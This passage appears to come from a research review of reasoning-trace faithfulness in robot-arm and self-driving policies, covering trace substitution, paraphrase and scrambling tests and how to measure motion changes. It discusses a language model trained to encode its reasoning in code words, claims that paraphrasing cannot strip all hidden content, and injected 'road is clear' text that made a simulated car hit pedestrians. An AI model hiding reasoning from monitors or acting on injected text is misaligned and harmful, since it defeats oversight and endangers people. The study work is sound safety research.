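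They had also specified in advance how to interpret each result. A gap as large as the drop caused by altering the trace would falsify the hypothesis, and they report that the hypothesis was falsified. No improvement over the third condition would have meant that the inserted trace contributed nothing, but there was an improvement. This is partial mediation, meaning that the trace can supply the goal but the instruction also influences the arm without going through the trace.

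The 38 points may overstate the instruction's own influence, since a network may perform badly simply because it receives two contradictory texts. Trinh and colleagues suggest rewording the instruction with synonyms, which changes the text without contradicting the trace.

The table also appears to show that a wrong instruction with a correct trace does more harm than a correct instruction with a wrong trace. Trinh and colleagues decided beforehand not to test this difference for significance, because ten tasks gave them only a 39% chance of detecting the effect they expected. In the October 2026 version of the paper, they describe the result as a comparison of two procedures and do not say whether the instruction or the trace has more influence.

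The editing procedure needs a better check, because the second and fourth conditions go through it and the first and third do not. The policy is deterministic, so putting its own trace back with a perfect splice would change nothing. When Trinh and colleagues ran this self-splice control at a single moment, the action values changed by up to 0.024, compared with 0.126 for swapped names. They have not run the control over whole attempts, so they do not know how much the editing procedure affects success.

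### Where the words mattered, and which ones

In an earlier set of runs on all four LIBERO suites, swapping names in the trace while keeping the instruction correct lowered success by 19.3 points on Goal, 6.2 on Spatial, 4.7 on Long and 3.2 on Object. The Goal figure differs slightly from the 20.8 points above because the later experiment used a rebuilt software environment.

Altered reasoning hurt performance most where the image reveals least about the task, but four suites are too few to show that this is the reason. Trinh and colleagues planned to test this explanation across all 40 tasks by counting the objects in each scene that were the same kind as the target. They dropped the analysis before computing any result because the count did not vary within three of the suites.

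The earlier runs also included six other edits to the trace.

| Edit | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the sentences | Within 2 points in every suite |
| Reverse direction words, such as "left" and "right" or "open" and "close" | Within 2.5 points in every suite |
| Add or substitute meaningless filler | Within 2 points in every suite |
| Replace half the tokens with random ones | From 96.7% to 92.3% on Goal |
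| Replace 25%, 75% or 100% of the tokens with random ones | 95.3%, 86.0% and 80.2% on Goal |
| Have the language model Llama 3.1 write a plausible but wrong trace | 0.5 points lower on average |

By contrast, Lin and colleagues' driving policy followed direction words that had been swapped in its reasoning. That policy only had to output a command made of similar words, whereas for the arm, a wrong direction in the text contradicts the image at every step.

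If the filler replaced the whole trace, as described in the first version of the paper, the result would mean that the policy does not need its trace. But according to the October version, the filler was added to the trace and left the object names intact, in which case the result would show only that extra text does no harm.

Random tokens lowered success on Goal almost as much as swapped names did, so a fall in success alone can't show that the arm follows the wrong names. Researchers also need to look at what the arm does when it fails.

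### Following the wrong name to the stove

Trinh and colleagues rendered videos of the first five attempts at turning on the stove with a correct instruction and an altered reasoning trace. In each trace, "stove" was replaced with a different name: basket, cream cheese box, moka pot, milk and cream cheese. The arm turned on the stove in the three attempts where the named object was absent from the scene. In the other two, the name referred to the cream cheese on the table, and the arm acted on the cream cheese and failed the task, in one case without ever touching the stove's knob.

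Five attempts at one task can only suggest a pattern, but a rough calculation supports it for this task. Of the 28 names that could replace "stove", ten refer to something in the Goal scene. If the policy always pursued the named object when it was present and otherwise followed the instruction, it would succeed about 64% of the time. The observed rate was 60.0%. But the same rule predicts many failures at putting the bowl on top of the cabinet, and the policy succeeded at that task 98.3% of the time with swapped names and 96.7% without them.

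The traces Llama wrote are also hard to reconcile with this rule. Llama was prompted to write plausible prose containing reversed directions, wrong target objects and poor approaches. In the first version of their paper, Trinh and colleagues suggest that these traces did little damage because they still mentioned objects in the scene. In the stove videos, however, only the names of objects in the scene misled the arm. If that pattern holds generally, a fluent plan for the wrong visible object should be the most misleading edit. Checking how often Llama changed the target would help explain the result.

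### Edits that made no detectable difference

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, replaced DeepThinkVLA's reasoning trace with seven kinds of substitute and found no reliable change in success. Four of the substitutes each reversed or changed one kind of claim, such as replacing "grasp" with "release". The other three were correct reasoning, gibberish and no trace at all. Every condition used the same 100 episodes. They ran the tests on LIBERO-Plus, with altered textures, altered lighting and distracting objects, because the policy succeeds almost every time on standard LIBERO.

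| Trace | Success | Change, with 95% interval | Gripper commands that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86% | – | – |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | +3 (−2 to 8) | 19.1% |
| Grasp state reversed | 87% | +1 (−4 to 6) | 26.7% |
| Object names changed | 87% | +1 (−5 to 7) | 25.8% |
| Spatial claims changed | 88% | +2 (−3 to 8) | 24.2% |
| Chosen action reversed | 91% | +5 (0 to 10) | 18.8% |
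| Gibberish | 90% | +4 (−1 to 9) | 22.2% |
| No trace | 91% | +5 (0 to 10) | 18.6% |

The edits did affect the arm, as the last column shows, but the effect depended on the presence and form of the text and very little on its meaning. Reversing the chosen action changed fewer gripper commands than gibberish did, although it should have the most direct effect on the gripper. Karnik and colleagues also measured how far the arm moved toward the object it was meant to handle. No edit changed this distance by more than 1.3 millimeters on average, and every interval included zero. They found that even in unedited runs, the gripper rarely moved as the trace stated.

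Some of the gripper commands may differ only in timing. Once an edit shifts the arm slightly, the gripper may close one chunk earlier or later than in the original run, and the comparison counts this as a difference. A self-splice control over the same episodes would show how much the editing procedure contributes to these differences.

### Can both results be right?

The instruction was correct in all of Karnik and colleagues' episodes, so their experiment matches the second condition in Trinh and colleagues' table, where wrong names lowered the score on Goal by 20.8 points. It has no condition like the one in which a correct trace raised the score by 47.8 points. A policy can use its trace to find the goal when the instruction is wrong and still depend on it very little when the instruction is right.

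The remaining conflict is smaller, but chance does not easily explain it. In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, swapping names lowered success by an average of 8.3 points across the four suites, with an interval from 4.8 to 12.2. In Karnik and colleagues' experiment, the interval for changed object names allows a fall of at most 5 points, so the two intervals barely overlap.

The mix of tasks could account for some of the difference. In Karnik and colleagues' larger LIBERO-Plus evaluation, 390 of 1,509 episodes came from the Goal suite. If the 100 episodes had the same mix, about 26 were Goal tasks, and a 20-point fall on those would produce only about five extra failures. A sample with fewer Goal tasks would produce fewer still.

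Yin and colleagues, who built DeepThinkVLA, replaced its reasoning trace with placeholders in one condition and with random text in another.

| Study and tasks | Own trace | Placeholder or no trace | Random text or gibberish | Object names changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, Goal | 96.8% | 96.0% | 60.2% | – |
| Trinh and colleagues, Goal | 96.7% | – | 80.2% | 77.4% |
| Yin and colleagues, all four suites | 96.8% | 96.5% | 85.1% | – |
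| Trinh and colleagues, all four suites | 95.4% | – | 90.1% | 87.0% |
| Karnik and colleagues, LIBERO-Plus | 86.0% | 91.0% | 90.0% | 87.0% |

Yin and colleagues infer that the policy uses a coherent trace when it has one and relies on what it has learned about images and actions when the trace is blank. Random text is worse than a blank because the network still processes it. This explains why deleting the trace barely affects performance, while corrupting it can cause a serious drop.

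The table also makes it harder to attribute the conflict to object names alone. Random text hurt the policy in both experiments on standard LIBERO, while gibberish did not in Karnik and colleagues' episodes. Even the two experiments on Goal differ by 20 points for random text, so details of the procedure must matter. For example, Trinh and colleagues drew random tokens from the policy's whole vocabulary, which includes the tokens that represent movements, so some of their random traces may have contained movement values as well as nonsense words.

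The object edits may have differed too. Trinh and colleagues changed every object name in the trace, and most of the replacements were absent from the Goal scene. If the arm ignores names it can't match to anything visible, the average drop in performance depends on how often the replacement is present. Karnik and colleagues give examples of their grasp and action edits but not of the names they substituted, so readers can't compare the two sets.

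A difference in training is a less likely explanation. Karnik and colleagues used the version of DeepThinkVLA trained with reinforcement learning, and the first version of Trinh and colleagues' paper describes their policy as trained that way too. Yin and colleagues argue that this training makes the trace matter more, so if the two groups used different versions, Karnik and colleagues should have seen larger effects than Trinh and colleagues.

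Yin and colleagues' own evidence for that argument is also weak. They restricted the simulated arm's joints, so it had to find new ways to carry out familiar plans. Masking the trace lowered success from 72.6% to 68.8% for the version trained with reinforcement learning and from 64.8% to 60.5% for the version trained only by imitation. The trace was therefore at least as useful without reinforcement learning.

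On balance, DeepThinkVLA's reasoning trace can determine its goal when the instruction and the image do not. When the instruction is correct, wrong text in the trace can still make the arm act wrongly in the Goal suite, but the main evidence that the arm follows the text's meaning is two failed attempts to turn on a stove.

### An experiment that would settle it

A better experiment would keep the instruction correct and give the policy a trace written for another of the ten Goal tasks, so that every trace describes something the arm could do in the scene. If the instruction is to turn on the stove and the trace describes putting the bowl on the plate, the experimenter can check for both outcomes. An arm that follows the trace will put the bowl on the plate, one that ignores it will turn on the stove, and one that is merely disturbed by it will often do neither. Trinh and colleagues also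 recommend scoring the substituted goal, and separating replacement names by whether the object is in the scene.

The experiment should use the same trained policy on the Goal tasks of both LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. Running 600 attempts per condition would narrow Karnik and colleagues' interval for object names from about ±6 points to about ±2.5. The experiment should also include a self-splice control over whole attempts and a condition with a blank trace. Comparing the first action chunk from identical starting positions would show which way each edit pushes the arm before small timing differences build up.

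### Correcting a real robot's reasoning

Zawalski and colleagues tested whether people could correct a real robot through its reasoning trace. They chose three tasks at which their embodied chain-of-thought policy usually failed: putting a mushroom in a tall cup, picking up an unfamiliar object and picking up any object that was not yellow. A person could interrupt each attempt once and give advice such as "release the mushroom now!" ChatGPT then rewrote the robot's trace to include the advice, and the policy acted on the corrected trace for five steps. The success rate rose from 32% to 80%.

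This is a substitution test in which the new text should improve the motion. A random disturbance is unlikely to add 48 points, though it might make an occasional attempt succeed. Two policies that don't write reasoning, OpenVLA and RT-2-X, received similar advice in their instructions and benefited less. The advice therefore seems more useful in the trace than in an instruction, at least for policies trained in these ways.

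One of the policy's earlier failures shows why correcting the trace provides stronger evidence than reading it. Asked to pick up a screwdriver, the policy labeled a hammer as the screwdriver and reached for it. The wrong label may have caused the reach, or one visual mistake may have caused both the label and the reach. If someone corrects the label and the arm then goes to the screwdriver, the text must have influenced the motion.

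The experiment lacks some controls. The operator saw the errors and chose when to step in, so the result shows what a well-timed correction can do, not how closely the arm follows its trace in general. Interrupting the robot and inserting its own trace or an irrelevant correction would separate the effect of the advice from that of the interruption. The types of advice also need separate scores, because "Release the mushroom now!" almost dictates the next action, while a robot told where the screwdriver is must connect the words to a place in the image.

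The policy also differs from DeepThinkVLA in ways that should give the text more influence. Its trace includes a movement phrase and the pixel positions of objects. The policy could rarely do the correction tasks unaided, so it had a lot of room to improve with correct text. In Karnik and colleagues' episodes, DeepThinkVLA already succeeded 86% of the time, and correct reasoning raised this by only three points. Chen and colleagues' deletion test on a real arm fits this explanation, because removing a similar policy's trace hurt performance most when the policy had to reach for unfamiliar objects.

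The content of the training traces may also matter. *ARC* (2026) examines a policy with a separate action network, trained either on traces in the style of Zawalski and colleagues or on short descriptions of the current subtask. In both cases, the action network attended mostly to the image and very little to the text. It attended to the text much more when the traces explained what effect each action should have, what to avoid and how to recognize completion. The object swap would be a useful next test of whether this attention affects the motion.

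## Paraphrased and scrambled reasoning in driving models

A paraphrase test rewords a reasoning trace without changing its meaning, unlike renaming an object, which changes the meaning but little of the wording. A model that uses the trace for its meaning should therefore give the same answer after the paraphrase. If the answer changes, something other than the meaning affected it, perhaps the word choice, punctuation or length.

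### Rewording a language model's trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues ran this test because they suspected that training could teach a model to hide information in its phrasing. For instance, a model rewarded for correct answers but penalized for long ones might pack extra information into its word choice. They had a language model reword the trace without access to the question, so that it could not add hints toward the right answer. They reworded only the beginning, because the last sentences usually state the answer, and let the original model write the rest. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task, so the phrasing was probably not why traces improved accuracy.

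A null result like this is convincing only if the test can detect hidden information when it is there. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, checked this by training a seven-billion-parameter model to write in code. They took 5,000 worked examples for each of three puzzle tasks, replaced the numbers and key terms in the traces with code words, and trained the model on the result. GPT-4o-mini then reworded the traces. If p is the probability of the model's answer after its own trace and p′ the probability of the same answer after the reworded one, their score is

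S = (log p′ − log p) / −(log p′ + log p).

The score is 0 when rewording makes no difference and approaches −1 as the answer becomes improbable. It separated the coded model from a normal one, most clearly earlier in training. When a model is confident, the score exaggerates small changes. For example, a fall from 99% to 95% gives −0.67. It is therefore mainly useful for comparing models, which is how Liu and colleagues used it.

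They also deleted traces, and replaced them with equally long traces about an unrelated task. If a model uses the meaning of its trace, it should perform worse when the trace is deleted or replaced with unrelated text, but about as well when the trace is reworded. Liu and colleagues caution that when a model has been trained heavily on one format, such edits may change its performance simply because they are unfamiliar. This concern applies to most robot policies.

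*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) argues that paraphrasing by a language model cannot reliably remove every kind of encoded content. An answer that stays the same after the reasoning is paraphrased is therefore weaker evidence that the reasoning contains no hidden code.

Robotics researchers reword the instruction more often than the reasoning trace. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), for example, compares a policy's action chunks under original and reworded instructions in LIBERO's Goal suite. This comparison shows whether the policy can follow a reworded instruction, but not how it uses its own reasoning.

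Scrambling is the reverse of paraphrasing because it keeps the words but destroys their combined meaning. If a scrambled trace affects the motion in the same way as the original, the effect did not come from what the sentences meant. In *VLADriveBench* (June 2026), Nguyen and colleagues at Uber AV Labs tried this on a driving policy.

### What the traces looked like before anyone edited them

The researchers tested three policies, ORION, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo v1.5, in the CARLA simulator. Each policy first drove through 15 scenarios without interference. Three language models read every reasoning trace and decided by majority vote what action it stated, whether it mentioned the one important object, what color it gave for a traffic light, and whether it included things that weren't there. A person independently labeled 200 traces and almost always agreed with the majority vote.

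ORION's traces described the scene less accurately than those of the two Alpamayo models. When a pedestrian was in the car's lane 10 to 20 meters ahead, ORION mentioned the pedestrian 25% of the time, compared with about 75% for both Alpamayo models. At that distance, 60% of ORION's traces included invented objects, compared with 20% or less for the Alpamayo models. Within 10 meters of a red light, most of ORION's traces mentioned the light, but only 54% of those mentions gave the right color. In a manual reading of 126 ORION traces, 14.3% contradicted themselves, while the rate for Alpamayo was below 0.2%.

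Mentioning a vehicle more often is not always better. As the car approached a vehicle parked in the next lane, the Alpamayo models often stopped mentioning it, while ORION kept mentioning it. Leaving it out was reasonable because it was not in the way.

To measure word-motion agreement, Nguyen and colleagues classified both the text and the motion as speeding up, holding speed or slowing down. Phrases such as "maintain speed" are ambiguous at low speed, so the text and the motion could each receive two labels, and any shared label counted as agreement. They calculated the agreement rate per meter of road so that a long wait at a red light would not dominate the average.

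| Scenario and distance | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car in the lane, 10–20 m | 92% | 64% | 13% |
| Pedestrian crossing, under 10 m | 92% | 40% | 47% |
| Green light, under 10 m | 88% | 62% | 50% |
| Red light, under 10 m | 77% | 87% | 96% |
| Pedestrian in the lane, under 10 m | 79% | 100% | 100% |

ORION's agreement was at least 74% in every scenario at every distance. The Alpamayo models did better than ORION in some scenes and far worse in others. Based on these figures, an overseer would probably trust ORION's words more to predict what the car was about to do.

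### Replacing a trace without leaving marks

Agreement cannot show whether the text affects the driving, so Nguyen and colleagues replaced the text. In ORION, they overwrote the three written answers about the scene, its objects and the driving decision just before the model produced the planning token. In Alpamayo, they overwrote the tokens between the trace's opening and closing markers. They then ran the new text through the network one token at a time, as in normal generation, to rebuild the key-value cache that the action expert attends to.

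A splice like this could shift the path regardless of the new text's content, because it might drop a space, split a word into different tokens or round numbers differently. The self-splice control catches such faults by turning the policy's own trace into plain text and back into tokens, which should leave everything after the trace unchanged.

For both Alpamayo models, the rebuilt cache matched the original bit for bit, and the paths were identical when the random noise was fixed. ORION's planner also received identical input, and its paths differed by less than two millimeters at three seconds, probably because of GPU rounding. The same control did change the action in Trinh and colleagues' robot-arm experiment. In the driving experiments, then, a shift of tens of centimeters must come from the inserted text. The control cannot show that this text is natural for the policy, because even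 a strange sentence can be inserted perfectly.

### ORION slows down for scrambled words

Nguyen and colleagues drove ORION down an empty city street with a green light. They took a reasoning trace that made the car slow down, which ORION itself had written on a drive, and inserted it at every step of a normal run. They measured how far ahead the planned path reached after three seconds. The path became shorter at 81.9% of steps, by 0.437 meters on average.

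Then they shuffled the words within each of the trace's three answers. The path became shorter at 81.4% of steps, by 0.429 meters on average. Finally, they replaced every word with "depicts", which occurs in all of ORION's traces on that street, and kept the trace the same length. The path became shorter at 90.4% of steps, by 0.846 meters, nearly twice the original effect.

Across nine random seeds, the averages were almost the same. The table compares them with the averages for other inserted texts and gives the car's mean speed when it drove in closed loop with the inserted text.

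| Inserted text | Change in planned distance at 3 s | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|
| ORION's own trace (self-splice) | 0 m | 6.45 m/s |
| The slowing trace | −0.43 m | 5.43 m/s |
| The slowing trace, shuffled | −0.42 m | 5.41 m/s |
| Pedestrian in the lane, slow down and stop | +0.19 m | 8.17 m/s |
| Red light, slow down and stop | +0.22 m | 8.18 m/s |
| Clear road, accelerate | +0.17 m | 6.35 m/s |
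| "depicts", 3 times in each answer | +0.23 m | 8.18 m/s |
| "depicts", 150 times in each answer | −3.72 m | 3.53 m/s |

The shuffled trace is weaker evidence than it appears, because shuffling removes the grammar but keeps every word. A policy that reacted only to the word "pedestrian" would behave the same after shuffling, even though it was responding to something meaningful.

The other rows rule out that explanation. The slowing trace describes a clear road, notes a stationary car 30 meters ahead, and recommends maintaining speed and following the lane. Nguyen and colleagues found that at many steps, changing the list of objects and the driving decision didn't alter the effect, but changing the bland description of the scene did. When the text contained an explicit order to stop for a pedestrian, the car sped up. The street was empty, so the image might explain why ORION ignored the order,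 but it can't explain why the car sped up, or why an order to stop and an order to accelerate lengthened the path by nearly the same amount.

The trace's length explains part of the effect. A few repetitions of "depicts" lengthened the path and many repetitions shortened it, although the trend was not perfectly smooth on this street. The wording also matters, because the hand-written acceleration trace is roughly as long as the slowing trace but had the opposite effect on the planned path. On a second, suburban route, the slowing trace shortened the path by 0.31 meters and the shuffled version shortened it by 0.24 meters, so word order may have contributed a little there.

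ORION's trace therefore affects the car's motion, but not through the meaning a reader would take from it. Nguyen and colleagues call the trace epiphenomenal, meaning a by-product with no effects of its own. That term is slightly too strong, since the text can change the car's speed by several meters per second. They suspect the effect comes from patterns in the training data that look arbitrary from outside. Karnik and colleagues found something similar on a robot arm, where gibberish changed more gripper commands than reversing the stated action did.

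Fu and colleagues, who built ORION, cited as a sign of "surprising interpretability" example drives in which the path matched the written decision. The two may well have matched because the language model and the planner respond to the same images.

### Alpamayo v1.5 moves in the direction of the words

On empty roads, Nguyen and colleagues inserted three one-sentence instructions into the Alpamayo models: accelerate because the road is clear, stop for a pedestrian blocking the lane, and stop for a stationary car blocking the lane. The first three columns of figures show the change in planned distance at two seconds. The last shows the change in distance driven after 5.9 seconds in closed loop, with 95% intervals.

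| Inserted text | v1.5, city | v1.5, suburb | R1 | v1.5, city, distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | +0.08 m | +0.23 m | +0.05 m | +0.2 m (−0.6 to 1.1) |
| Stop for pedestrian | −0.35 m | −0.33 m | −0.04 m | −14.9 m (−21.9 to −7.9) |
| Stop for car | −0.39 m | −0.33 m | −0.07 m | −20.1 m (−23.0 to −17.1) |

Every planned path changed in the direction of the text. Shortening the path by 0.39 meters over two seconds is equivalent to gentle braking, at about 0.2 meters per second squared. But in closed loop the effect built up, because each new plan started from a car that had already slowed and the experimenters inserted the order again at every step. The car was 2.1 meters behind after two seconds, 10.2 after four and 20.1 after 5.9. When the experimenters put the car's own trace back instead, it ended 0.6 meters behind, with an interval that just reaches zero.

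The acceleration text made no clear difference to the distance driven on the city street, possibly because v1.5 was already driving about as fast as it would go. On the suburban route, it made a large difference. With its own traces, v1.5 tended to stop for speed bumps and animals that existed only in those traces, and it finished none of its four attempts. With the acceleration text instead, it finished all four. This is better evidence about ordinary driving than the stop orders are, because it suggests that errors in the policy's own traces had contributed to the car's poor progress.

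The experiments don't show how much of each sentence v1.5 uses. Both stop orders begin with "Stop" and the other text begins with "Accelerate", so a policy that responded only to the first word would produce the same results. The Alpamayo conditions included no shuffled text. They also included no sentence that gave a reason to stop without ordering a stop, and the same omission makes the Li Auto replacement test hard to interpret. Alpamayo v1.5 follows the command, but the evidence that it follows the reason is weaker.

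Alpamayo R1 responded in the same directions as v1.5 but more weakly. Nguyen and colleagues report a three- to fivefold difference, although their printed averages for the stop orders give a five- to eightfold one. They attribute the difference to v1.5's extra reinforcement learning, part of which rewards agreement between text and action. That is plausible, but v1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. R1 also drove too erratically on these roads for a clean closed-loop test.

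### Why the agreement scores pointed the wrong way

ORION scored higher on agreement between text and motion, but Alpamayo v1.5 was the model whose text affected the driving. ORION's score was high because its text and motion both depended on the image. Alpamayo's score was low largely because of timing. The car began to brake early and was already crawling well before it reached the obstacle, while the trace was still about slowing down. An observer would score a mismatch between the text about braking and the car's steady low speed, even if that text had slowed the car a few seconds earlier.

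The scoring rule allows for this only at speeds up to one meter per second, where holding speed counts as consistent with an instruction to slow down. Above that speed, small fluctuations can decide the score. If a car is moving at 2 meters per second and its trace includes an instruction to slow down, a controller target of 2.1 meters per second counts as disagreement, while a target of 1.9 counts as agreement.

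Between 2 and 4 meters per second, the rule gave holding speed as the main label for almost all of the Alpamayo models' motion, regardless of the text, so any agreement depended on the second label. This may be partly because the rule makes speeding up or slowing down the main label only if the target speed differs from the current speed by more than 10%, and the controller runs ten times a second. If the target applies to the next tenth of a second, a car at 3 meters per second would need to brake firmly, at 3 meters per second squared, before slowing down became its main label. ORION's car used a different controller, so the two designs' scores may not be directly comparable.

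Manalu and colleagues found the same reversal in another experiment, this time with steering. They collected real-road scenes in which a policy's trace said the car would move left or right, then checked which side the planned path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its trace in 66 of 74 scenes, while Alpamayo v1.5's matched in 71 of 155 and R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance. But when they edited the decisions in the traces, v1.5's path changed much more than AutoVLA's. Their steering measure is crude, because a car that nudges left around a parked truck may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path, and a bend in the road can outweigh the nudge. The result still supports the conclusion that how often a path matches its trace is a poor guide to how much the trace influences the path.

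### A clear road in words, an obstacle in view

If a policy acts on its trace, a false trace could cause a crash. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles in the simulated road. At every step, they used the trace to tell Alpamayo v1.5 that the road was clear and it should accelerate. When v1.5 used its own traces, it stopped for the obstacle every time.

With the false text, the car hit a pedestrian standing near the curb in all four trials and one standing in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped as usual, despite the text, when the obstacle was a stationary car filling the lane.

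Nguyen and colleagues conclude that visual salience, or how strongly an obstacle stands out in the image, limits how much the text can influence the policy. The difference between the pedestrian and stopped-car results is large enough to take seriously despite the few trials, but the one-trial difference between the two pedestrian positions means very little. They did not measure salience separately, and a car differs from a pedestrian in kind as well as in size. The policy may have learned a stronger link between a blocked lane and braking. Moving one obstacle closer in small steps, or changing only its size, would show whether salience explains the difference.

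The finding fits partial mediation, with the balance between image and text depending on the scene. A test on an empty road can therefore overstate the influence of the text, because nothing visible in those runs required the car to stop or prevented it from stopping.

Leaving an obstacle out of the trace is less dangerous than falsely stating that nothing is there. The collisions occurred when the trace included that false statement. At 10 to 20 meters, v1.5's own traces failed to mention a pedestrian in the lane about a quarter of the time, but the car still stopped in every obstacle trial in which the model wrote its own text.

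Nguyen and colleagues see a trade-off. A policy that follows its trace gives overseers useful information but lets errors in the text affect its driving. ORION's driving is only loosely connected to its trace, which in their view makes the trace uninformative but protects the car from those errors. The claim about policies that follow their traces is well supported. The claim that ORION is protected is doubtful, because it drove about a quarter faster when the text warned of a pedestrian, which suggests that text can make driving less safe even when the policy ignores its meaning.

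### Reworded traces on familiar roads

License restrictions kept Nguyen and colleagues from testing the Alpamayo models on the kind of real-road recordings used to train them, so the tests used a simulator. Its images differ from the training data, which probably makes the models rely more on text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe the Alpamayo effect sizes as upper bounds and expect only the directions of the effects to hold on real roads. ORION was trained on CARLA images, so its results don't have this problem.

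Manalu and colleagues tested both Alpamayo models on 349 real driving events in the format they were built for. Their October 2026 experiment also includes a true paraphrase. They had Llama 3.1 reword each policy's trace without changing its meaning, and inserted the result by the same route as their other edits. For an edit T, they report

Δ = d(T) − d(paraphrase),

where d is the average displacement error between the path after the edit and the path after the policy's own trace. A positive figure means that the edit moved the path more than harmless rewording did.

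| Edit | ORION | AutoVLA | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace deleted | 0.18 m | 0.67 m | 0.22 m | 0.01 m |
| Filler of the same length | 0.19 m | 0.44 m | 0.03 m | 0.10 m |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.02 m | 0.11 m | 0.07 m | 0.48 m |
| Decision rewritten to a different one | −0.02 m | 0.26 m | 0.48 m | 0.64 m |
| Decision negated | 0.11 m | 0.04 m | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |

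ORION's figures come from 799 scenes in a different set of real-road recordings, so comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons between columns. Alpamayo v1.5 responded to all three changes of decision but hardly at all to losing its trace. Like some language models, it does not need the text but follows it when it is there. The text therefore still has a modest influence on v1.5 on familiar images. The largest effect was about a fifth of the effect of blanking out the cameras. Average displacement error does not measure direction, so these figures cannot confirm that the real-road path moved the way the new decision implied.

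ORION showed the opposite pattern, which agrees with the CARLA results. Deleting its text or replacing it with filler moved the path more than changing the decision did, and changing the decision moved the path no more than rewording it did. Similarly, replacing the decision did not move DriveMind's path.

But these figures don't show how far rewording alone moves the path, because Manalu and colleagues subtract the paraphrase's effect as a baseline and don't report it separately. The differences in the table would be the same whether rewording shifted v1.5's path by five centimeters or by half a meter. If the shift were five centimeters, v1.5's large responses to new decisions would be good evidence that it uses meaning. If it were half a meter, v1.5 would be sensitive to both meaning and phrasing, and an overseer could accidentally change the car's course while tidying up a sentence.

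Researchers have tested driving policies with paraphrased reasoning traces that keep the original meaning, but they have not published the most important figure, which should be easy to produce from the existing runs. A fuller test would use several paraphrases of each trace, all the same length as the original, because changing the number of words alone was enough to change ORION's speed. No one seems to have run a paraphrase test on robot arms.

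## Measuring faithfulness when the output is continuous motion

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, an edit to its reasoning trace either changes the answer or doesn't, so experimenters can count the changes. Alpamayo outputs a path with 64 waypoints, and almost any edit to its reasoning trace moves them at least slightly. To decide whether an edit mattered, an experimenter must make three choices, each of which can change the conclusion: how to measure the distance between two motions, how large a distance counts as a change, and what to use as a noise baseline, meaning the distance that appears when nothing relevant has changed.

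### Four ways to measure a change

Here are two hypothetical changes to a car's 6.4-second path on a straight road. In the first, the car swings out by one meter to pass a cyclist and returns to its line, all within three seconds. In the second, it drives 0.1 meters per second faster.

| Change | Endpoint shift | ADE from the original path |
|---|---|---|
| One-meter swing around a cyclist | 0 m | 0.23 m |
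| 0.1 m/s faster | 0.64 m | 0.33 m |

Both measures give the trivial change in speed a higher score than the maneuver that protects the cyclist. The endpoint shift does not capture the swing, and ADE reduces its effect by averaging over the whole path.

If endpoint shifts are measured with a sign, such as forward or backward, random differences cancel out over many runs, but real effects can cancel too. When Nguyen and colleagues gave ORION 50 repetitions of "depicts" in each answer, the planned distance at three seconds shrank by only 0.09 meters on average. Yet the path changed by more than 0.1 meters at 83% of steps, becoming shorter at 59.3% and longer at 23.7%.

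Judging direction by a path's endpoint can also make a path seem to contradict the trace when it doesn't. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo v1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin, but its path ended 6.58 meters to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved right. Relative to the center of its lane, the car moved from 0.96 meters right to 0.54 meters left, which matches the trace. Manalu and colleagues compared the stated direction with the side on which the path ended, so they would have counted this path as a contradiction. Their measure may partly explain why the median endpoints of v1.5's "left" and "right" paths differed by only 0.01 meters in their data.

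ADE has no sign, so noise always adds to it. It also depends heavily on the reference path. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes with degraded camera images. The heaviest image noise raised ADE against the recorded drive only from 2.00 to 2.30 meters. But the deviation from the path the policy had planned from clean images exceeded five meters in 70.6% of scenes. A path can move a long way and still be just as far from the recorded drive, for instance if it goes from two meters short of the recorded position to two meters beyond it.

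The five-meter figure also overstates the deviation. Under Priyadershi and Frtunikj's formula, it is the square root of the summed squared distances at all 64 waypoints, so five meters corresponds to an average shift of at most 0.63 meters. A shift of that size could leave a car in its lane, though Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the deviation as enough to carry a car across several lanes at highway speed.

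Task success measures only whether the motion was good enough, so it can miss changes that the text causes in the motion. In Karnik and colleagues' tests on a robot arm, edits to the text changed about a fifth to a quarter of the gripper commands without reliably changing success. Task success can also overstate the text's influence on the motion. If a grasp is barely secure, an edit that shifts the gripper by only a few millimeters can turn a success into a failure.

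The fourth measure is the change in log-probability, which Lin and colleagues used for their reasoning contribution. It can detect a drop in a policy's confidence in an action before the action changes. But it can exaggerate a tiny change in motion. Suppose a policy assigns 90% to one of OpenVLA's 256 movement bins and 5% to the next, and an edit swaps the two figures. The original bin becomes 18 times less probable, but the command changes by only 1/256 of its range. The measure can also miss a large change, because researchers usually compute it for one reference action. Suppose the reference is a recorded gentle stop, and an edit changes the policy's preferred motion from waiting to swerving. If the gentle stop is as improbable as before, the measured change is zero.

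### The spread under unchanged input

Alpamayo's action expert starts from random noise, so the same images and the same trace can produce different paths. With *o* for the observation and *z* for the trace, each of the ten refinement steps described in *Alpamayo-R1* is

a_(t+0.1) = a_t + 0.1 × v(a_t, o, z),

where a₀ is the random starting point and v is the direction of change that the network predicts. The words are random as well. The example code that NVIDIA published for a later model, Alpamayo 2 Super, samples them at a temperature of 0.6, a setting that sometimes selects a word other than the most probable one.

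Suppose that, with identical input, the end of the path is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one meter, and that an experimenter counts any difference above 0.5 meters as a change. Two runs with nothing edited will then be counted as different 72% of the time. A single pair of runs also could not reveal a real shift of 0.3 meters. The experimenter would need about 90 runs with the original trace and 90 with the edited one for that shift to be twice its standard error.

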